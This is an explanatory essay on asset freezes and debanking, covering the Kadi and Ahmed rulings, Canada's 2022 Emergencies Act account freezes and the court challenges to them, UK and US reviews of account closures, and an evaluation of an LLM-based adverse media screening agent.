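| Living costs | Money for food, rent, medicine and a lawyer | For a day or two at most |
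| Prompt release | The account back as soon as the ground for the freeze ends | It arises later |
| Redress | Corrected records, and compensation if the freeze was wrongful | It arises later |

The leading European case on notice, reasons and review concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A UN committee put him on its list of al-Qaida supporters in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets because the UN had listed him. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges accepted that the EU did not have to warn him beforehand, since a warning would have let him move the money. But it had to give him the reasons when it froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and a court could check them. Almost seven years later, it still had not given him the reasons.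 The judges left the freeze in place for up to three more months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

*Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) was mainly about whether British ministers had the legal authority to freeze people's assets. They had made freezing orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which let them carry out Security Council decisions without a vote in Parliament. One order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The UK Supreme Court quashed it because the Security Council had not asked for freezes on suspicion alone, and ministers could not impose so severe a measure without clear authority from Parliament. The court also struck down part of a second order because it gave people on the UN's list no effective way to challenge their freezes.

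In 2010, Parliament passed a temporary Act to keep the freezes in force, then a permanent one. According to the UK government, the permanent Act raised the threshold for a final designation from reasonable suspicion to reasonable belief and created an independent review of how the system worked. The reviewer's *Third report on operation of TAFA 2010* (2013) describes the post as completely independent, with access to secret papers. The sanctions law that later replaced this part of the Act returned the threshold to reasonable grounds to suspect.

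The UN added its own review in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for people on the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the listed person and recommends whether to keep the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a review. The office deals only with that list, which now also covers Islamic State, so people under other UN sanctions cannot use it.

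### Why the freeze comes before the hearing

If a bank had to hear the customer before freezing an account, the money would often be gone, because it can leave in seconds and even a quick hearing takes days. *POCA reform in 2026*, an article by the law firm Irwin Mitchell on new British powers to recover the proceeds of crime, likewise says that early freezes are meant to stop people moving assets beyond reach. It adds that a freeze can disrupt business payments and personal obligations before anyone has made a final finding.

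This argument justifies delaying notice and the hearing only until the money is secure. It doesn't justify withholding an explanation after that. It also gives little reason to block payments for living costs, since people can't hide large sums by paying rent. And it applies only when a freeze is meant to preserve money or keep it from somebody, which was only part of the purpose in Canada.

### People described by what they did

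The Canadian protest began as a convoy of truckers who opposed new vaccine rules for crossing the border. It reached Ottawa on 28 January 2022 and grew into an occupation of the city centre. By 14 February about 500 vehicles were there. Protesters had also blocked several border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, which normally carries more than C$390 million in trade a day. At Coutts in Alberta, police had just seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to murder.

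On 14 February 2022, the federal government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which Parliament had passed in 1988 and no government had used before. The next day it made regulations restricting protests and an order setting out what financial institutions had to do.

A sanctions list gives a bank names and often birth dates. The order gave neither. Its text, Department of Justice Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), defines a designated person as anyone who "is engaged, directly or indirectly" in an activity that the Regulations prohibited. The main ones were:

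- taking part in a public assembly that might reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace, by seriously disrupting traffic or trade, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence
- bringing a child to such an assembly
- travelling to one
- entering Canada, as a foreign national, in order to take part in one or help it
- collecting or providing property to help one, or to benefit somebody taking part.

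The Regulations covered far more people than the drivers blocking the streets. In *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal pointed out that they applied to peaceful protesters who merely walked over to an assembly where others were blocking traffic. They also applied to people who gave those protesters food or water.

The definition was also in the present tense, so someone who drove home on Thursday was no longer a designated person on Friday. To apply it, a bank would have had to know where its customers were and what they were doing each day, which bank records rarely show. A card payment at an Ottawa petrol station could come from a protester, a journalist or a resident.

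The institutions covered by the order included banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms, crowdfunding platforms and payment companies. Each had to do three things:

1. It had to stop dealing with any property that a designated person owned or controlled, and stop providing that person with financial services. There was an exception for existing insurance policies, except those on vehicles used in the protests.
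2. It had to determine "on a continuing basis" whether it held such property.
3. It had to tell the federal police, the RCMP, or the intelligence service, CSIS, without delay about any property it had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, along with any related transactions.

Another section allowed federal and provincial bodies to give information to the institutions. The order also protected institutions from civil claims "for complying with this Order". A bank that froze the account of somebody who had no involvement in the protests had arguably not complied with it, so the wording may leave that customer a claim, though it would be hard to win if the bank had acted on a name from the police. The order did not give similar protection to a bank that left an account open because it was unsure whether the order applied to the customer.

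### From proclamation to revocation

Most of the dates below come from the appeal judgment. The last is from Parliament of Canada (2022), the record of a committee hearing where a Finance Department witness described how the freezes ended.

| Date in February 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | The government declares the emergency |
| 15 | The Regulations and the order take effect. The RCMP starts sending information to financial institutions. Police reopen the Coutts crossing |
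| 16 | The government asks the House of Commons to confirm the emergency. Police clear the blockade at Emerson, Manitoba |
| 17 to 21 | Police in Ottawa arrest 196 people, charge 110 of them and remove 115 vehicles |
| 21 | The House of Commons confirms the emergency. Institutions start to unfreeze accounts after updates from the RCMP |
| 23 | The government revokes the emergency, which ends the order |
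| 24 | By this date, institutions have unfrozen every account they froze under the order |

### Who chose the accounts

Denis Beaudoin, who oversaw the financial measures at the RCMP, said in an affidavit that the force mainly shared information about people whom the Ottawa and Ontario police had already identified in criminal investigations, and about trucks and other vehicles in central Ottawa. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) describes the people on its list as "influencers" in the protest and as owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave. The RCMP has always said that it did not give banks the names of donors.

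Under the text of the order, however, many donors were designated persons, because anyone who gave money to support a prohibited assembly while the Regulations were in force was providing property to help it. The police chose to pursue a much smaller group than the law described, but a customer reading the order could not have known that.

Banks also had a continuing duty to find designated persons themselves. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, they did not know how to do this, and neither the order nor the Regulations gave them a method. The RCMP said it could try to supply the names of people the police had arrested, according to notes of a meeting, and otherwise told institutions to "leverage the news" and use public information from the internet and social media. The judges found the prospect of banks having to identify customers in this way "troubling in the extreme".

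The people involved still disagree about who decided to freeze accounts. The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) states that financial institutions had "the onus to determine which financial products should be frozen". Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), a government briefing, goes further and says that institutions stopped dealing with designated persons "at their discretion". In testimony republished on openparliament.ca (2022), the general counsel of the Canadian Bankers Association told a parliamentary committee that the RCMP made the decision and the order then required the bank to freeze the account.

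The text of the order supports part of each account. It did not make the RCMP's names binding, so a bank had to decide whether the customer fitted the definition. But once a bank had decided that the customer did, the word "must" left it no discretion. In practice, a bank could not check whether a customer's truck was still parked outside Parliament, and overruling the police would have been risky. An MP asked whether any institution had received evidence from the RCMP and not frozen the account, and the exchange on openparliament.ca shows that it was still unclear whether institutions had that choice.

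An industry group told MPs that the discretion had caused confusion and possibly "an uneven application" of the measures, as quoted on openparliament.ca. A likely example from the litigation is Kristen Nagle, a nurse who opposed vaccine mandates, stayed in a hotel near the protest and said she had supported other participants. She argued in court that she was a designated person, but the RCMP did not give her name to any bank, and nobody froze her accounts.

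Disagreement about who decided to freeze an account also affects the customer's right to reasons. If a customer asked why the account was frozen, the bank could answer that the police had supplied the name, and the police could then answer that the bank had made the decision.

### How many accounts

The appeal judgment puts the number of frozen accounts at about 257. They belonged to designated persons among about 57 people and entities whose details the RCMP disclosed between 15 and 23 February. The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), which argues for a further appeal, uses the same numbers. If all 57 had accounts, that is an average of between four and five each.

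Other official figures differ. On 22 February 2022 a Finance Department official told a House of Commons committee that institutions had frozen up to 210 accounts, which held about C$7.8 million. The later public inquiry heard evidence that about 280 accounts were frozen, holding about C$8 million. The lowest figure is a running total from before the freezes ended. The gap between 257 and 280 is harder to explain, but the RCMP's figure of 257 covers accounts frozen as a result of its disclosures, so the higher one may include some that institutions found by themselves. The two figures may also differ in whether they include credit cards and lines of credit, which were frozen as well as bank accounts.

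Insight Monitor, a newsletter on financial crime, cites public officials who said that institutions froze only the accounts of people on the RCMP's list. If so, the duty to search the news had little effect and the count of 257 should be nearly complete. None of these figures is a count of the people affected, because freezing a joint account also stops a spouse who never went to Ottawa from using the money.

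Canada's freezes affected far fewer accounts than the hundreds of thousands suspended in Thailand, and they lasted nine days at most. The police kept their list short, but the order set no limit on the number of accounts, and a bank with better tools for searching social media could have frozen many more under it.

### Notice, joint accounts and living costs

The order did not require anyone to tell customers about a freeze, before or after it happened. Beaudoin confirmed that the RCMP did not contact the suspects in the Ottawa and Ontario investigations before it shared their information. In a question recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP later asked whether banks had received any clear direction, verbal or written, about notifying customers. The text of the order does not settle this. Because the order was public, people at the protest had a general warning that a freeze was possible, but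 they could not learn from it whether a bank had frozen their own accounts, or why.

Joint accounts were a harder problem because a freeze typically covers the whole account, even if only one holder is the target, as a witness for the financial industry explained on 7 March (openparliament.ca, 2022). The witness also said that the industry had asked the Finance Department about "humanitarian exceptions", because the order contained none. The department was still considering the request when the government revoked the order.

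In court, the government defended freezing joint accounts by arguing that a protester could easily have evaded the freeze if the other holder had kept access to the money. The risk of evasion is a good reason to limit access to the balance, but a weaker one for leaving a family with nothing, because a fixed weekly sum for groceries and rent would have done little to help a protester keep a truck in Ottawa.

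Canada already had sanctions laws with safeguards that the 2022 order lacked. The *Justice for Victims of Corrupt Foreign Officials Act (Sergei Magnitsky Law)*, which allows sanctions on foreign officials, has sections on mistaken identity and reasonable expenses. The *Special Economic Measures (Venezuela) Regulations* (2017) also provide for mistaken identity and for repeat applications. A foreign official accused of corruption therefore had clearer routes to relief than a Canadian trucker whose account was frozen. The government could have copied such clauses into the 2022 order without delaying the first freeze.

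### Getting an account back

A designated person who stopped taking part in the protests was entitled to normal service again, because the definition no longer applied. The government relied on this in court and argued that the order was designed so that accounts could be frozen and unfrozen quickly. But banks could not tell when a customer had left Ottawa. According to industry testimony on openparliament.ca, they unfroze accounts when the RCMP told them that the customers were no longer designated persons. The RCMP began sending those updates on 21 February, so someone who left on 17 February could have waited four days or more for money that the law no longer allowed the bank to withhold.

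According to the same testimony, at least one customer got an account unfrozen without waiting for the police, by showing the bank that they had left Ottawa and stopped taking part. A chance to answer should work this way, with the customer supplying the missing fact and the bank willing to consider it. However, the order did not inform customers that they could do this or require banks to listen.

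The official advice was similarly informal. A Finance Department official suggested that anyone whose account was frozen by mistake should call the bank's customer service, then contact the RCMP if the answer was unsatisfactory. The official, whose remarks are on openparliament.ca, had not heard of any mistaken freezes. This is weak evidence that there were none, because no office was responsible for receiving and counting complaints.

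Insight Monitor reports that some money remained inaccessible after the other accounts reopened, including funds under court restraint orders and funds moved into escrow. This is consistent with the Finance Department's statement that every account was open again by 24 February, because the department was describing freezes under the emergency order and the remaining restrictions had other legal grounds. A customer whose account stayed frozen would have needed to know the legal ground for the freeze to challenge it.

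Customers had few formal ways to seek redress after their accounts reopened. The Emergencies Act allows people who suffer loss because of emergency measures to seek reasonable compensation from the government. But the order had no procedure for disputing a designation or correcting a record. The MP who asked about notice also asked what banks should do with any flags left on customers' files. A flag that outlasts the order could count against a customer years later, for example when a bank decides whether to close an account.

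### A freeze meant to make people leave

The government's best argument is that if the protesters had stayed, the police would have had to remove more of them by force, perhaps with children present. The Attorney General of Canada quotes Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, as calling the financial measures "highly impactful" yet "proportionate" because they encouraged people to leave without force. The measures were brief, and the police used them against few people. On the government's reading of the order, anyone could end the freeze on their accounts by going home, and the police could not prevent it.

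The 2022 freezes were meant to get protesters to leave, which differs from the purpose of an ordinary sanctions freeze and weakens the case for secrecy. A warning defeats a freeze meant to preserve stolen money, but it may persuade a driver to leave without any freeze at all. The RCMP could have told a truck's owner that the bank would freeze his accounts the next morning unless the truck was gone.

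The government also wanted to cut off funding for the blockades, and a warning would have made that harder because a driver could have withdrawn enough cash to stay another two weeks. This gave some reason to freeze accounts first, particularly those of organisers who controlled donated money. The reason was weaker for a driver whose account held only household savings. Once the bank had frozen an account, it was not a reason to deny the customer an explanation, money for living costs or a review.

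The freezes may well have persuaded some protesters to leave, but the evidence here is not enough to separate their effect from that of the police operation. The government told the Supreme Court that the proclamation "worked", and officials have said that protesters left because of the freezes. The protest did lose momentum after the RCMP began sending names, but police were also preparing and then carrying out a large operation in Ottawa, with 196 arrests in five days. Police had already cleared the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February, before the order existed.

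### Was there an emergency at all?

The order was lawful only if the emergency declaration behind it was lawful. Under the Emergencies Act, the government needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to the security of Canada and that the situation was a national emergency. In this case, a national emergency meant a situation that exceeded the capacity or authority of a province and could not be dealt with effectively under any other Canadian law.

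Rouleau's inquiry, which the Act required, reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people over seven months, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*. It concluded in February 2023 that the government had met this "very high threshold". However, Rouleau also thought that better policing and more involvement from all levels of government could have avoided the emergency, as CTV News reported in *9 things you might have missed in the emergencies act inquiry report*.

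The Canadian Civil Liberties Association continued its court challenge. Its lawyer told Law360 Canada that the inquiry's conclusion did not make the case redundant (*Federal Court review of emergency declaration not redundant after Rouleau Inquiry report*, 2023). An inquiry examines what happened and recommends changes, but only a court can rule that the government broke the law.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the federal government had exceeded its powers under the Emergencies Act. The Act takes its definition of a security threat from the law that governs CSIS, and the relevant part requires serious violence, or the threat of it, against people or property. Mosley held that this meant at least bodily harm to people, and that economic damage from blocked borders did not count as violence against property. The weapons at Coutts did qualify as a threat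 of serious violence, but police had already dealt with them under ordinary criminal law. CSIS had not considered the protests a security threat under its legal definition. Mosley also found that the provinces had been able to handle the protests everywhere except Ottawa, and he saw no clear reason why Ontario could not have brought in more police and compelled tow-truck drivers to help there.

He acknowledged that the decision had been difficult. He wrote that if he had been at the government's table at the time, he might have agreed that invoking the Act was necessary, and that he was judging with hindsight and a fuller record.

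The government has made that admission central to its appeal. It argues that the courts should have asked whether ministers, given what they knew on 14 February, acted reasonably in concluding that there were grounds for an emergency, rather than deciding for themselves whether the grounds existed. It also warns that the Act will be useless in many real crises if blocking a country's main ports can never count as serious violence.

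On 16 January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld Mosley's ruling. The judges accepted that the government had faced a serious crisis that might have turned violent. But they treated the definitions in the Act as legal limits that a government cannot loosen just because events are moving quickly. This is the better reading, because Parliament wrote the law to prevent a repeat of the excesses under the War Measures Act. The government's concern about ports is still a reasonable argument for Parliament to change the definition.

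The ruling means that, as the law now stands, the freezes lacked lawful authority from the first day. The banks could hardly have known this, because the first judgment came almost two years after the freezes and the appeal judgment almost four. A bank that receives an official order cannot decide for itself whether the government had the power to make it. The bank, or an AI agent working for it, can only check whether the order is genuine and whether its wording covers the customer.

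### What breached section 8

The courts also considered section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. Reports of the result have been confusing. For example, JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) says the appeal court found a breach in the framework for sharing information and freezing accounts, but that describes the 2024 ruling better than the 2026 one.

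Mosley had found two breaches. He held that a freeze was a seizure, because most people would see it that way if the government made their bank balance unavailable, and that disclosing customers' financial information to the police was a search. He found both unreasonable because the order did not require an objective standard. An RCMP superintendent had confirmed under cross-examination that the force needed only a bare belief before it acted.

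The appeal court agreed with him about the disclosure but not about the freeze. The judges explained that section 8 protects privacy, not the use of property. Freezing an account reveals nothing about its owner to the police, so the order's section on freezes did not authorise a search or seizure in the Charter's sense.

The breach was in sections 5 and 6 of the order. Section 5 required institutions to give customers' information to the RCMP or CSIS, and section 6 allowed governments to give information to institutions. The Federal Court of Appeal's short summary of the judgment, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), focuses on the disclosure required by section 5 but cites both sections.

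The judges objected that institutions had to hand over information without a warrant or any other prior approval, on a "reason to believe" that could rest on a news story. They also objected that customers had no notice and no way to seek a review, and that the police could use the information to prosecute them. Some of the offences carried up to five years in prison. The government had argued that the strict standards of criminal law should not apply because the purpose was to end the blockades, not to collect evidence. The judges replied that nothing in the order stopped the police from using the information as evidence.

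They also listed ways the government could have done less damage to privacy. It could have barred the police from using the information in prosecutions, or required a court's permission first. It could have given banks a reliable source of information on their customers' activities, set a higher standard of suspicion, required approval in advance or created a review procedure. Most of these would have added only a few lines to the order. Approval in advance would have taken time, which is the strongest point in the government's favor, but a judge could have examined 57 names.

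### The question that remains open

The appeal court's two rulings on the order leave open whether a government may freeze a person's account without a fair procedure. The section 8 ruling is about privacy, and the ruling on lawful authority would have been the same even if the order had contained every safeguard in the table.

The most direct protection is in an older statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights of 1960, which prohibits depriving people of the enjoyment of their property except by due process of law. The Attorney General of Saskatchewan argued that the order denied frozen customers even minimal protection. For procedural reasons, the judges declined to rule on this argument. As an intervener, Saskatchewan could not add issues to the case. Nagle and her organisation raised the same point but lacked standing because nobody had frozen their accounts. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys,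 protesters whose accounts had been frozen by banks, had not raised it on appeal.

Mosley had rejected the argument in 2024. He reasoned that pausing the measures for lawyers and hearings would defeat the purpose of emergency powers and burden the courts, given how short the measures were. That answers a demand for a hearing before the freeze, but not the more modest demand in *Kadi* for reasons and a hearing soon afterwards. Court review was available in theory, and applicants first filed on 17 and 18 February 2022, while the order was in force. But the first judgment came in 2024, too late to help anyone pay rent during the freeze.

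The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, as well as cross-appeals by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation. The court's online case file, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists the review of emergency proclamations and the limits on Charter rights among the issues, but not the Bill of Rights. The government's full written argument is due by 1 February 2027 and the last of the interveners' arguments by 10 May 2027. As of 29 October 2026, the court had not set a hearing date.

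## Closing and refusing accounts

Closing an account is permanent, but the customer normally gets the balance back. A bank needs much less justification to close an account than to freeze one. In the UK or the US, it can usually close an account for commercial reasons, as long as it complies with the contract and discrimination law.

Debanking means closing or refusing an account against the customer's wishes. People use the word for at least four practices:

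- A bank suspects a particular customer of crime and ends the relationship.
- A bank withdraws from a whole class of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, because they seem risky or cost too much to check. Regulators call this de-risking.
- A bank objects to a customer's reputation or politics, or expects other people to object.
- A bank fears a sanctions penalty and drops a customer whom it may lawfully serve.

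Fear of sanctions can lead banks to close accounts that the law does not require them to close. In 2025 the US imposed sanctions on several judges of the International Criminal Court. EU law does not require a French bank to close such a judge's account, but the bank may do so to protect its access to dollars.

One closure can have several of these motives. A bank that drops a Syrian aid charity may be worried about terrorist financing, the cost of checks, bad headlines and sanctions. The motive determines what the customer can do. A customer under suspicion may be able to produce an invoice that explains a payment, but an invoice won't help if the bank has stopped serving the whole sector.

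### How alerts add up to a closure

Suppose a corner shop's weekly cash deposits trigger a transaction monitoring alert once a month. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, large US banks filed about one suspicious activity report for every 25 alerts. At that rate, the bank would file three reports on the shop in a little over six years, without anyone finding that the shop had done anything wrong. US examiners expect banks to have a procedure for deciding when to close an account after repeated reports. If this bank's limit is three, the shop loses its account, and the bank cannot tell the owner about the reports.

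Although no rule requires it, an agent that recommends closing an account should count separate grounds for suspicion instead of alerts, because several alerts may rest on one fact. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, and an alert is ten times as likely for a launderer as for an honest customer. One alert then raises the probability of laundering from 0.1 to about 1 percent. Three independent alerts would raise it to about 50 percent, because each multiplies the odds by ten. But if all three come from the same weekly takings, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 1 percent.

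Risk scores can make the problem worse. Banks commonly rate each customer on details such as country, occupation and use of cash. A high score brings closer monitoring, which produces more alerts. If those alerts feed into the score, the score rises even though the customer has not changed.

Cost can lead the bank to close the account sooner. If the shop earns the bank £100 a year and each alert takes £20 of staff time, twelve alerts cost £240. UK rules allow a bank to drop a customer for being uneconomical, unless the customer has a basic bank account. The nine largest providers must offer these free accounts to eligible people who cannot get another account. Automation could help customers, because a bank that can check an alert for a few pence has less reason to drop customers who trigger alerts.

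### Coutts and the British reviews

Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, decided in late 2022 to end its relationship with Nigel Farage, who had led campaigns for Britain to leave the EU. In July 2023 Farage published an internal dossier he had obtained through a data protection request. It showed that a reputational risk committee had discussed his public statements and press coverage, and thought his views were at odds with the bank's position as an "inclusive organisation". NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist. A law firm hired by NatWest later concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because the relationship lost money, but that concern about his public statements had supported the decision.

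The government asked the FCA how often firms closed or refused accounts. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) uses figures from 34 banks and payment firms for the year to June 2023. The figures were too inconsistent to average, so the table gives the range for the middle half of firms.

| Type of account | Applications declined | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.1–6.7% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.2–3.4% |
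| Business | 0.2–11.4% | 0.05–1.8% | 1–6.9% |
| Basic bank account | 1–35.7% | 0.03–1.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

Many of these closures were not debanking in any useful sense, because nobody was using the account. Inactivity was one of the two most common reasons for closure, and concern about financial crime was the other. Firms gave a customer's opinions as the reason in only four cases, plus four complaints. When the FCA asked about them, most turned out to concern behaviour, such as racist language towards staff. In announcing the results, the FCA concluded that no firm had closed an account "primarily" because of political views.

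That word leaves room for a case like Farage's, in which opinion was one reason among several. The evidence was also thin. For the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), officials read case files, looking in particular for politicians, activists and commentators. They found few such cases, partly because banks' data did not identify these people, and none in which politics was the reason. The FCA then asked senior managers to sign statements that they were confident their firms did not close accounts over lawful opinions. But many firms had filed large numbers of closures under "other", and some files were missing or too brief to show why the bank had acted. The review is good evidence that openly political closures are rare in the UK, but weaker evidence about closures in which politics was an unrecorded factor.

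The FCA found that firms used "reputational risk" loosely. Some files cited it when the real worry was the safety of staff. In one example, a customer had a spent conviction for a non-violent offence, and the FCA could not see how that threatened the bank's reputation.

Cases of banks withdrawing from whole classes of customers are easier to find. Charities reported that banks wanted every signatory to come to a branch whenever one of them changed, although some charities are hard to check, including one with more than 100 trustees. Adult entertainment businesses lost accounts at banks that said they accepted the sector, and some people in the industry reported that banks had closed their relatives' accounts too. Representatives of Muslim communities told the regulator that people with "Muslim-sounding" names were more likely to be refused, and others suspected that software was flagging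 key words. These reports come from the people affected, so they do not show how common the problems are. The reports about names are plausible, though, because a name that resembles many list entries produces more false alerts, and a bank may find it cheaper to refuse an applicant than to resolve the alerts.

Neither review counted the accounts that banks closed for fear of sanctions. In 2023 the FCA accepted that a bank may legitimately consider its reputation when dealing with sanctioned people or their close associates, which makes it harder to separate fear of sanctions from other motives.

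### What US regulators found

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told regulators to look for politicised debanking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. Its preliminary findings (OCC, 2025) list sectors that the banks restricted between 2020 and 2023, including coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, payday lending, adult entertainment and digital assets. The OCC counted extra reviews and approvals as restrictions, so a company in one of these sectors had not necessarily lost its account.

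The final report, from October 2026, drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) summarises its main cases. PNC refused a media company a line of credit after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away abortion rights groups and a gun rights organisation. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risk had barely changed.

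Jonathan Gould, the head of the agency, called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. That is fair for some of the cases, and the altered records at JPMorgan are hard to explain innocently. However, the agency could not determine how common the practice was, and not every case showed that politics had caused a refusal. For example, TD Bank had raised concerns about an anti-immigration group, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify. The cases Brown describes also concern loans and services to organisations, so they are little evidence of why people lose their current accounts. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), Gould said banks need not serve everyone but should judge each customer on objective, risk-based criteria.

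Banks reply that the law pushes them to close accounts. They must vet customers for financial crime and may face large penalties if they miss it, while secrecy rules stop them from explaining a closure that followed a suspicious activity report. Trump sued JPMorgan in January 2026, claiming that it closed his accounts for political reasons. The bank denies this and says it prohibits political discrimination. Regulators had also encouraged some of the conduct they now condemn. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* points out that many of the practices appear consistent with the OCC's own earlier criteria for reputational risk. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) see political motives in the OCC's report.

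The banks' explanation probably applies to more closures, since crime concerns are the main reason in the British figures and political cases are few. But outsiders can't easily verify it, because a bank that acted on a confidential report must keep the report secret, and a bank that closed an account over the customer's politics can hide its reason by staying silent too. The OCC made this point when it warned that compliance could serve as a "pretext".

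Political pressure can also cause closures. Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 people had recently lost their accounts abruptly. Experts thought the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. The government was also investigating banks for dropping other groups of customers, so if the experts are right, banks were under conflicting pressure from the same government.

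### Notice and reasons

The UK now has the strongest general rules of the three jurisdictions in the table. The EU's rules come from its directives on payment services and payment accounts.

| Account | Notice of closure | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| UK, contract made since 28 April 2026 | 90 days | Specific enough for the customer to understand the decision |
| UK, older contract | Two months | None required |
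| EU, ordinary account | Two months | No general duty |
| EU, basic account | Normally two months | Written grounds, unless security or public policy prevents it |
| US | Whatever the account agreement provides | Optional |

The new British notice must also mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a bank to keep an account open or reopen it. But HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) sets out several exceptions. A bank may depart from the requirements if it has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime, and it need not give any notice if it cannot complete legally required customer checks. Other exceptions cover some harassment offences and customers who gave false information when they opened the account. A bank should therefore clearly explain its decision to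 close an account because it is unprofitable, but may not have to tell a customer anything if it suspects fraud.

Some customers whose accounts are closed can still get a basic account. UK banks cannot refuse one on reputational grounds, but the FCA saw no evidence that banks told customers this when closing their accounts for that reason. An agent that drafts closure letters could easily check whether the customer qualifies and include this in the letter. Residents of France have a legal right to an account, as do businesses in Belgium.

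US banks may explain a closure as long as they do not reveal a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require an explanation. When a US bank refuses an applicant because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, it already has to name the agency so the applicant can dispute the record.

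The main US reform of 2026 is a rule issued jointly by the OCC and FDIC (2026), in force since 9 June. It stops the two agencies from criticising banks over reputation risk or pressing them to drop customers for their views. The rule gives customers no new right against a bank, and the FDIC (2026) confirms that it imposes no obligations on banks. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026), the agencies argue that reputation risk has not helped to predict bank failures and has made examinations subjective.

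The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further and is taking action against the nine banks (Compliance Week, *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*, 2026). This may exceed the bureau's authority and break its own promise to avoid "novel legal theories", according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

### How a news search becomes a score

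According to the OCC's preliminary findings, under one bank's policy "negative media and/or controversy" around a client might warrant heightened review. Another bank told staff to escalate relationships that could lead to negative news coverage, and parts of a third called for extra review of customers who had experienced demonstrations or blockades. When people did the searching, such policies mostly affected customers who were famous or applying for something large. An AI agent can search for news about every customer every night, so the same policies could affect many more customers.

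Banks have a good reason to look. Adverse media screening means searching public sources for signs that a customer is involved in crime, and a newspaper may expose a fraud years before a court does. Keyword searches do this badly, because they cannot tell an arrest for fraud from the "arrested development of the project". Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that reads the pages instead:

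1. It searches Google for the person's name and takes the top ten results.
2. It splits each page into overlapping passages and selects the ones most relevant to each question it has to answer.
3. A language model answers three questions about each page on a scale from 0 to 1, with reasons. How confident is it that the page describes a person with this name? How negative is the description? How high-risk is the activity?
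4. The software averages the answers to each question across the pages.
5. The model receives the scores and reasons and decides, again from 0 to 1, how risky it would be to do business with this person.

The final score is therefore another judgement by the model. No formula links it to the averages.

The researchers tested the agent with three models on four groups: computer scientists who publish a lot, politically exposed persons, people on regulators' warning and penalty lists, and people on OFAC's SDN List. These are the average scores.

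| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' lists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People on the SDN List | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The groups are in the right order, but the wide gap before the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a search for someone on the SDN List will often return pages that report the sanctions, and the model may only have to read the answer. People whom regulators had fined, banned or warned about are a harder test, and their average score of 0.179 was close to the politicians'. Since no score can be below 0, at most 36 percent of them can have reached 0.5, so a bank that investigated only scores above 0.5 would have missed at least 64 percent of them.

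The averages also don't show how many innocent people would score high. By the same arithmetic, the computer scientists could average 0.029 even if almost 6 percent of them scored 0.5 or more. The true share is probably much lower, because Chernakov and colleagues report that these scores cluster near zero, but they give no error rate for any threshold.

The identity question is also flawed, because it checks whether a page describes a person with the customer's name. An article about either of the two listed Khalid Mehmoods meets that test, no matter which Khalid Mehmood is the customer. A user can add a birth date or an employer to the search, but this helps only if the articles mention them. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may confuse people with common names. They also note that it reads only English sources, gives old stories as much weight as new ones, and produces scores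 that are not calibrated probabilities. They intend it to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

### When the bad press is about lawful opinion

None of the four groups was made up of people who had received hostile press coverage for something legal. The politically exposed group's low scores are only mildly reassuring. Politicians attract criticism, but databases of politically exposed people include many minor officials the press has never criticized, and an average would hide the few who are controversial.

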